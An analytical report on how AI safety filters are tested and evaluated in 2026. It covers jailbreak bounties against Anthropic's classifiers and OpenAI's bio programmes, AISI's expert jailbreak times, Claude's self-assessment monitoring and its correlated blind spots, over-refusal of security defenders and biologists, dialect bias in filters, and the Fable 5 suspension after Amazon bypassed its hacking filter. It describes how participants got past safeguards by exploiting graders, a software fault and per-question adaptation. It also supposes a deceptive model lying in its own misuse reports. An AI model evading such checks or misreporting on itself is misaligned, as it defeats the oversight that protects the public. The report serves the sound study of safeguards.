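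In the first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten weapons-related questions that the filter should block. They chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous to reveal. Participants had to find one approach that would get the guarded model to answer all ten.

A reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless, so the trial also needed a way to grade answers. The team put each question to a model without safeguards and made a checklist, or rubric, of the details that recurred in its answers. A grader model then counted how many of those details appeared in a participant's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards.

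The rubric measures how much an answer overlaps with another model's answer, not whether the instructions would work. Many of the highest-scoring reports benefited from this. Some answers gained points through length, and others responded to a softened version of the question. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had succeeded mostly by exploiting the grading rather than by getting past the filter.

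Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the system to answer. Unlike real attackers, they received a description of the system's architecture and, for most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed.

To estimate how long participants spent on their attacks, the team divided the usage logs into short blocks of time, counted every block in which a participant sent something, and calibrated the totals against a survey of participants. Participants received $50 per response, regardless of the hours they reported. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the bottom of that range, although participants who overstated their hours in the survey could have inflated the whole range.

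### The first bounty and the public demonstration

About 800 people applied for the first bounty. Anthropic invited 405, and 183 of them made a serious attempt, which the team defined as at least 15 queries with at least three of them blocked. They submitted 113 reports. Only one described an attack that got all ten questions answered in at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, and that attack depended on the software fault that let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

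Nine reports earned a pass on more than six questions. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report earned a pass on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. But the trial tested the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the result shows what a filter can withstand when its operator does little to limit wrongful blocks.

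Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that even a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues answer that building a weapon takes many steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which matches their best participant's rate, and otherwise gets partial information. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

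That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but in the trial more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. An attacker might also find the missing steps in a textbook, or need the model for only one step. Willison's objection is therefore strongest where a single answer can do serious harm.

The team also replayed a tenth of the recorded prompts against different versions of the system. The unguarded model gave passing answers to about 16% of them, and the model with trained refusals to 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The unguarded model's rate was probably low because participants had altered the questions so much to get them past the filter. The 14% probably understates how easily people could beat trained refusals alone, because participants had written their prompts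 to get past the classifiers too.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second needed considerable adjustment for some questions. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

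Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the winners took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even after passing seven questions, they needed three hours or more of active work for the eighth. Fifty hours is a little over one working week, a serious obstacle to a curious teenager but not to a determined group.

Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. Participants could submit an answer to the automatic grader and quickly learn whether it was detailed enough. The winners needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question, whereas someone building a weapon could check an answer only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have investigated users who kept setting them off. The demonstration was harder in one respect, because a real attacker doesn't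 have to finish in seven days.

The passing answers were mostly worse than an unguarded model's. On seven of the eight questions, they averaged 59% to 75% of the unguarded model's rubric score, and on the other they scored slightly higher. But participants moved on as soon as they passed, so these scores don't show how good the answers could have become.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss of quality more directly. They applied two attacks of a kind that had beaten the older filter to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's accuracy even less.

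The money also affects who takes part. Anthropic calculates that its top reward in May 2025, $26,000, would pay a skilled person $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. Only people who succeed earn that rate, and the average across all participants' estimated hours was about $20 an hour for the first bounty and $15 for the demonstration. Someone who could sell a working jailbreak for more than the bounty has a reason not to report it, and Anthropic says it watches black markets for signs of this.

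### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties on four successive designs and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, their term for attacks that get passing answers to at least six of eight questions. In the table below, a universal jailbreak is an attack that gets passing answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks among them |
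|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The rates fall from each design to the next, or at least don't rise, but they rest on very few events. Suppose the exchange classifier was really no better than the older pair, and every query had the same small chance of finding a vulnerability. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the two systems' combined queries, so about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities should have turned up there. The chance of two or fewer is

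$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

Luck alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. For the production system, the same calculation gives an expected 3.1 of 14 vulnerabilities, and luck would produce one or none about 15% of the time.

Pooling the three newer designs gives stronger evidence of a difference. Together they received 59% of all queries, so about 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities would be expected among them, but they had eight. Chance alone would produce eight or fewer less than 5% of the time. Grouping them is somewhat justified because all three judge the reply together with the request, but choosing a grouping after seeing the counts can make a difference look stronger than it is.

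These calculations also assume that vulnerabilities are found independently. But one participant who finds a promising approach may submit several related attacks. The 13 vulnerabilities could then represent far fewer separate discoveries, which would make the comparison even weaker.

Nor were the queries equally productive. For the last two systems, Anthropic changed the rules in ways that could push the rate in either direction:

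- Participants no longer used up credits when they queried the model. Free queries encourage people to send more of them, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the filter is no better.
- They received sample questions with rubrics, and the maximum reward rose to $35,000. Both should have helped them to find more.
- Anthropic paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions and more for universal ones, so participants had less reason to submit an attack that stopped at six.
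- Four of the eight questions were new, and some questions are much harder than others.

The filters also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the classifiers largely determine how well the whole system resists attacks. In the last trial, participants sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. At that pace, many of the queries were probably small variations or came from scripts, so the number of queries is only a rough measure of human effort.

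Discovery times show a less clear trend. Participants reported that the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average, and the production system's only one took 30. Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest *minimum* time for any of the four. But a filter with 13 discoveries will usually have a shorter minimum time than an equally strong filter with only one.

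The new rules did correct one fault of the earlier trials, which had given participants no reason to improve an answer once it passed. They now earned 5% more for each answer that reached three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail.

The cascade's zero in the last column counts only universal jailbreaks found in the bounty. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants found none in 569,000 queries, so they were evidently not the strongest attackers available. The same could be true of those who tested the production system, for which Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak.

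### The bounty before Fable 5

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for both models, reports that a bounty on Fable 5's hacking safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. In a separate test by an outside partner, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, with or without one of 30 published jailbreaks. This test used fixed attacks, so it has the same weaknesses as a benchmark.

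Zero successes set a limit on how easy a filter is to break, and the limit depends on the hours. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is

$$e^{-rT}$$

The chance of seeing no success falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A trial of 1,000 hours without a success therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 330 hours. The production system's 1,736 hours rule out rates above about one per 580 hours. These hours are totals across all attackers, and ten people can put in 330 hours in less than a week. The calculation applies only to attackers of similar skill.

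Despite the zero result, Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks probably impossible to prevent completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models calls breaking the hacking safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken them, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

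The launch announcement also says that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The announcement reports less progress from the bounty than from these few specialists.

### How long specialists need

AISI has the longest public record of expert attacks on different companies' systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, though the time needed varied. In a test of one system's safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. With another system, released six months later, the work took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

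This roughly fortyfold increase is the clearest evidence that safeguards can become much harder to beat, but it comes from comparing only two systems, both unnamed. The timing also measures only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

Progress was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than models run on companies' own servers. Simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems.

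AISI found little sign that greater capability alone makes models more resistant to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA with their results in a public competition to attack AI agents, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences. This fits the large difference between subjects, since companies have concentrated their strongest filters on biological weapons.

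Seven hours is much less than the 33 hours the fastest winner of Anthropic's demonstration needed. The systems, questions and pass marks differed, so the gap can't be attributed to skill alone. But AISI's testers are professionals, and their result, like that of the experts who broke the cascade, suggests that a bounty tends to overestimate how long the best attackers would take.

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that a leading model can still be jailbroken quickly. The testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against hacking requests, according to The Decoder. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both report that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration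 problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version stopped the attack. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the system, and it is unknown how much OpenAI has changed it since.

### OpenAI's stricter target

OpenAI's bounties on biological risks require a harder task than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got all ten questions answered, starting from a new chat and without setting off moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The next spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding app.

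A patient attacker can adjust the approach for each question, as the winners of Anthropic's demonstration did, instead of finding one prompt that works on everything. OpenAI's main prize requires a single prompt, so if nobody wins it, that is weaker evidence of safety than if nobody succeeds in an equally long trial that lets participants adapt. The $10,000 prize in 2025 came closer to testing what a patient attacker could do.

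In July 2026 OpenAI turned the scheme into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme, described in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), covered GPT-5.6 and, until later that month, GPT-5.5. A permanent programme suits a filter that keeps changing, since a result from April may not apply to the version running in July. But participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the announcement doesn't include the number of hours, attempts or successes in earlier rounds. OpenAI could have raised the reward because nobody had won, or because somebody had won and it wanted to attract better attackers.

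## What live services catch, miss and wrongly block

Trials with paid attackers measure how hard a filter is to break, but only a live service shows how often it wrongly blocks ordinary users. Operators have published a few figures on this.

### What the published rates count

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, and each counts something different.

| Figure | System | Unit | What it counts |
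|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percentage points | Classifiers of early 2025 | Conversations | Refusals added to the model's own |
| 0.073% | Two-classifier design, rebuilt for a later paper | Production traffic | Refusals |
| 0.05% | Probe and separate classifier, December 2025 | Queries | Queries the filter would have refused |
| Under 5% | Fable 5 at launch | Sessions | Sessions in which a weaker model took over |

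Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, a nearly eightfold difference, but the two figures are measured differently. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, which excludes flagged conversations that the model would have refused anyway. The older system's flag rate must therefore have been at least that high, so the comparison may understate the improvement. Sharma and colleagues also sampled whole conversations, which can contain many queries. The same filter would have a lower rate per query, so this difference in units overstates the improvement.

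The 0.05% also comes from a shadow deployment, in which the new filter ran on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and recorded its decisions without enforcing them. Users had no reason to reword a flagged question and trigger the filter again, so it might produce more flags with blocking switched on.

The 0.073% system, which Cunningham and colleagues label "last generation", was their own version of the older design, not the system behind the 0.38% figure. They set its thresholds so that it refused only 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a much stricter limit than Sharma and colleagues had set.

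The production system refused about a third less traffic than the rebuilt version. Two of the intermediate designs refused even less, with rates of 0.038% for the single exchange classifier and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. If these rates come from similar traffic, most of the fall from 0.38% happened before Anthropic changed the architecture, and stricter limits on wrongful blocks probably explain much of that fall. The new architecture mainly saved computation and made the filter harder to break.

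The figure for Fable 5 looks a hundred times worse than 0.05%, but it covers hacking and other subjects as well as weapons, and users usually still got an answer from the weaker model. It also counts sessions. If each request has the same independent chance *q* of causing a fallback, the chance of at least one in a session of *n* requests is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* at 0.05% and 100 requests in a session, that comes to 4.9%. A long coding session can easily contain that many.

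Some users meet fallbacks much more often than others. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, and that the sessions in a developer's product are not a random sample. At launch the biology classifier flagged almost every biology question, so a biologist could have met a fallback in nearly every session despite the low average.

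Outsiders can test the classifier one subject at a time. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of academic exam questions, to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 as a control. Exam questions are tidier than what a working scientist types, and the results describe the classifier only at the time of the test, since Anthropic can retune it on its servers without changing the model.

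### A model that reviews its own conversations

These rates don't include misses. To find some of them, Anthropic has the model that wrote the reply run a second check afterwards, which *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

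The user sees none of this, and the assessment doesn't become part of the later conversation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article whose headline describes the practice as covert, round-the-clock monitoring of users. The check adds less than 2% to the computation because the server still holds the model's intermediate results for the conversation, so the model only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

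Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. This training counted only errors in the assessments, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to imitate the misuse in the conversations being assessed. Reinforcement learning then scored Claude on criteria that included choosing the right category and setting a priority close to the stronger model's.

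On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the ones that classifier rates high-priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between the two, so they don't count harmful conversations that both miss.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also far too high for blocking. If one in 1,000 of the hypothetical service's 10 million exchanges broke the usage rules, a much broader category than weapons requests, self-assessment would flag 7,800 of the 10,000 violations and about 99,900 harmless exchanges. Only about 7% of its flags would be right.

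Anthropic gets round this by looking at accounts. Every night its system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. If five flags in a day triggered a review and errors were independent, a harmless account with 100 conversations would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching five, while an account with ten violating conversations would have about a 99% chance. But errors are not independent for a customer whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as a security company, which could be falsely flagged many times a day. An administrator can therefore add a note to the instruction saying, for example, that a customer has permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software.

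Another advantage of delayed review is that silent flags give attackers no feedback to adapt to. In Anthropic's tests, using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened cut the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this limited reduction to the feedback attackers get from being blocked. However, someone who needs only one dangerous answer may already have it by the time the nightly review runs.

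The method works better with larger models. In a test of four model sizes at a 1% false positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. When the researchers removed all examples of either hacking or fraud from the training data, detection of the removed category barely fell, which suggests that Claude relied more on general understanding than on memorised categories.

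Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods missed. The company traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer and reported them to NCMEC. That count can include requests Claude refused, so it doesn't measure how much abusive material the model produced. In September, the flags from self-assessment led Anthropic to a group automating romance scams with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Self-assessment also recorded cases in which Claude had taken actions that users hadn't authorised.

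These discoveries show that the earlier filters missed a great deal, but they can't show what self-assessment misses. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) identifies the most likely gap. Self-assessment relies on the same model to detect that it has been fooled, with the prompt that fooled it still in context. A small separate classifier may understand less than Claude, but a prompt that got Claude to cooperate will not necessarily get past the classifier too.

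This is a problem of correlated errors. If an attacker convinces Claude that a request comes from a hospital's safety department, Claude may answer it and then also record it as harmless. The instruction to reflect could help Claude notice the deception in some cases, and the 94% suggests that it often doesn't need to, because many violations involve no elaborate deception. The 94% is much weaker evidence about skilled attackers. A future model that deliberately deceived its users could also lie in the assessment, and Claude may inherit any blind spots of the model that taught it. O'Shei expects companies to keep separate controls that the model can't talk its way past, which is sensible given this weakness.

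Anthropic, by agreement, doesn't retain some business customers' conversations, which makes it harder to spot misuse spread over many requests. In November 2026 it opened a public test of a system for these customers that looks for such misuse while the data stay in the customer's own cloud, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

### Defenders, biologists and safety researchers

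Filters tend to block people most often when their jobs involve the same material as an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, argues that this harms security teams. The title refers to the time defenders lose when a model refuses to analyze malware or explain a working exploit. The analyst then has to do the work by hand, possibly during an intrusion.

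Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a breach of its systems. The commercial model it normally used refused to help with the forensic work. Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Most companies couldn't have made that switch at short notice, because they don't run such models themselves.

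One refusal in a crisis doesn't show how often this happens, and Bianco gives no rate. The article advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, which would help to produce one, and to keep a second model ready. Bianco also argues that defenders now have less reason to accept refusals. They used to accept them because commercial models were far ahead of the free ones, but much of that lead in reasoning has gone.

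Biologists had a stronger complaint about Fable 5 at its launch, and Anthropic in effect conceded the point when it retrained the biology classifier.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew covert limits on people it suspected of developing competing language models. AI researchers had objected more to the secrecy than to being blocked. The system gave the targeted users worse answers by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. A researcher comparing models could have published false results without knowing it. Anthropic replaced the limits with visible fallback, which lets users report errors, but it expected more false positives as a result and gave no date for reducing them.

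Safety researchers can trigger several of these checks. Someone studying whether a model's stated reasoning is honest may ask for reasoning that the check against extracting it blocks, and someone studying jailbreaks has to write them. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026), which follows an AI system's refusal of a cofounder's request, argues that the damage extends beyond lost answers. It claims that training a model to withstand sophisticated persuasion makes it "paranoid" about anything near a forbidden subject. The evidence is one incident and an analogy with human trauma. If the argument is right, it favours separate filters over trained refusals, because a filter doesn't change the model's character and an operator can correct it.

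### Letting vetted users through

Operators don't deny that they block defenders. Anthropic calls cybersecurity particularly challenging for safeguards and hopes that developers, governments and researchers can agree on a standard that permits defensive work while preventing misuse. It also invites security researchers to submit possible hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5. A filter that uses only the conversation often can't distinguish defenders from attackers, because both may type the same words. The operators' main response is to identify the user.

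GPT-6 Astra's jump from 2.4% to 92% on exploit-writing tasks suggests that the verification programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI can help professionals who qualify far more than any plausible improvement in a classifier.

A large security company can qualify more easily because it can document what it does, whereas a student or an unpaid maintainer of free software may have only the work itself as evidence. Users also need to be verified before an emergency, because a hospital that first needs help with malware on the night of an attack can't wait for its application to go through.

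Attackers also have reasons to want vetted accounts, and some could probably get them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes criminals who stole AI access keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. A verification programme might reasonably accept a record of paid bug reports as evidence.

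Employment doesn't guarantee that a user is trustworthy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes a document in which Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious actor could probably have escaped its biology filters by getting a job with one of its contractors. Vetting therefore works best when the operator keeps monitoring vetted accounts and limits each one to the kind of work described in its application.

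### Dialects, languages and image generators

Other wrongful blocks depend on how people write. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for image generators on the same requests in Standard American English and five other varieties of English. A language model rewrote 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones in every dialect, and a different model translated the results back and checked that they had kept their meaning.

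One open-source text filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% of those in African American English and 43.8% of those in Chicano English, a variety spoken in Mexican American communities. A prompt for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in Standard American English and 0.69 in African American English, above the filter's threshold of 0.5.

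The pattern varied by dialect. The same filter treated Indian English almost exactly like the standard variety and flagged harmless Jamaican English less often. Latent Guard, which Liu and colleagues designed to match meanings instead of spellings, caught 37.3% of harmful prompts in Standard American English and 52.4% in African American English. But it also flagged about twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in Standard American English, so it was partly reacting to the dialect itself.

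OpenAI's moderation model, by contrast, flagged 0.2% of the harmless prompts in standard English but caught only 30.0% of the harmful ones. Its detection rate was 3.1 percentage points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English. The 30.0% rate is low partly because the harmful prompts came from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, which includes categories, such as copyrighted characters, that OpenAI's model isn't designed to detect. In a smaller test, the model also missed more harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German, and more in Egyptian Arabic than in formal written Arabic.

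The filters were reacting to something about the dialects, not just to unfamiliar text. Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until the embeddings had moved as far as they did in the dialect versions, but the errors didn't reproduce the effect. The image generator handled the dialects nearly as well as the standard variety, so the fault lies in the text filters.

Training data explain much of the gap between varieties of English. When the researchers retrained the open-source filter with equal numbers of examples from all six varieties, the gap disappeared. Most of the benefit remained when they kept the data unbalanced but sampled evenly from each variety during training. This is encouraging for operators, who are unlikely to find as much labelled text in Jamaican English as in the standard variety.

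A weakness of the study is that its dialect text was machine-written. A model asked for African American English may use more nonstandard spellings than a real person would, and checking that the meaning survived doesn't test for this, so the sizes of the gaps may be inaccurate. But error rates also differ between languages in tests with no dialect rewriting. For example, a guard model from Astroware blocked about two in three harmless prompts in Hindi.

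Users of image services often can't tell what the rules are. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2024 audit, tested five image generators with prompts about people in situations that might attract social stigma. The models' behaviour differed from the operators' published guidelines, and they sometimes censored too much. Someone who is refused a picture of a person like themselves may reasonably take the refusal as a judgement, and the guidelines may not explain it.

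Such audits are rare for practical reasons. *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, explains that most cover a single service and only English, that many services don't provide an interface for automated testing, and that auditors need many pictures because the output varies randomly. AlgorithmWatch used 8,700 pictures to study how three generators depicted politicians.

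The timing of tests also matters. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned media references to the candidates into prompts and sent them to three platforms every week near the end of the campaign. A single test could have missed a policy change like Midjourney's ban on pictures of Biden and Trump.

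### Whether attackers go elsewhere

A filter can work perfectly and still prevent little harm if the people it blocks get the same help from another model. Anthropic's threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models, which have the strictest hacking safeguards.

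Those safeguards are only one possible explanation. Fable 5 was available for only the last few months of the period. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. It could also report only the cases it had found, so any unnoticed successful attack on Fable would be missing. And since Fable's classifiers redirect hacking requests to an Opus model, some people who tried to misuse Fable may have ended up misusing Opus.

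The report does show that weaker models with weaker filters were useful enough to attackers. A group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used Claude at every stage of operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, extortionists broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic eventually stopped these operations, but only after its filters had let much of the activity through.

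Other attackers avoid filtered models. Bianco writes that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own computers after commercial providers banned them. They can choose a model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one that refuses. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

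Neither account measures what filters prevented. Both describe attacks that went ahead, and a prevented attack leaves no victim to report it. Suppose filters stop attempts that would have done *B* of harm, a share *s* of that harm was due to people who then switch to another model, and those people achieve a fraction *q* of what they would have done. The harm prevented is

$$B(1 - sq)$$

If nine-tenths of blocked attackers switch to another model and do half as much damage with it, the filters still prevent 55% of the harm. If the other model is just as good, they prevent only 10%. A rise in attacks with open models would be consistent with either case, and also with a general increase in hacking unrelated to filters.

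There is indirect evidence that *q* was below 1 for at least some attackers in early 2026. The espionage group could have used a free model and avoided the risk that an American company would read its conversations and pass them to the authorities. It used Claude anyway, presumably because Claude was better or more convenient. As open models improve, that advantage shrinks, and the hacking filters on commercial models will prevent less harm even if they catch as much as before.

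## Three incidents of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether getting past a hacking filter matters if weaker models offer the same help. In two other incidents that became public that year, the filter was either switched off or not set up to block the harmful material.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

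Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the hacking filter. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June, during a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct these events in *The week that changed AI* from interviews with people on various sides. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

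On Friday, 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models stayed available.

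The government worried about what the model could do if its filter failed. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick's letter said officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that an administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Officials didn't consider other companies' models a comparable threat, because none surpassed Mythos.

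Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute.

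Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its strongest model. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the bypass had only reached the safety margin, where the filter deliberately blocks work that is probably harmless. The company warned that if every developer had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

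The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these answers did little harm, but weaker evidence about how far someone could have taken the same approach, which is what the government had to worry about. Officials published nothing to show that it could have gone further, though, and Anthropic says the directive didn't specify the concern. The filter's design also supports Anthropic's argument. Fable 5 passes blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so a perfect filter would have sent Amazon's researchers to a model that could find the same vulnerabilities, unless that model's own safeguards stopped them.

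Many outside security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and considered the work it described ordinary defence. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings weren't unique to Anthropic's models. Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had more than 80 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

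CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They added that security workers had joked on launch day about how little defensive work Fable 5 would do. The signatories' expertise deserves considerable weight, but they were also customers who had lost a tool, and most had probably not seen Amazon's report. Moussouris had seen it because Anthropic supplied a copy.

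Other critics objected to the procedure. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export limits on advanced models might sometimes be justified but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. Export control specialists told Reuters that companies generally give users remote access to AI models without exporting them, and that the regulations don't cover remote access.

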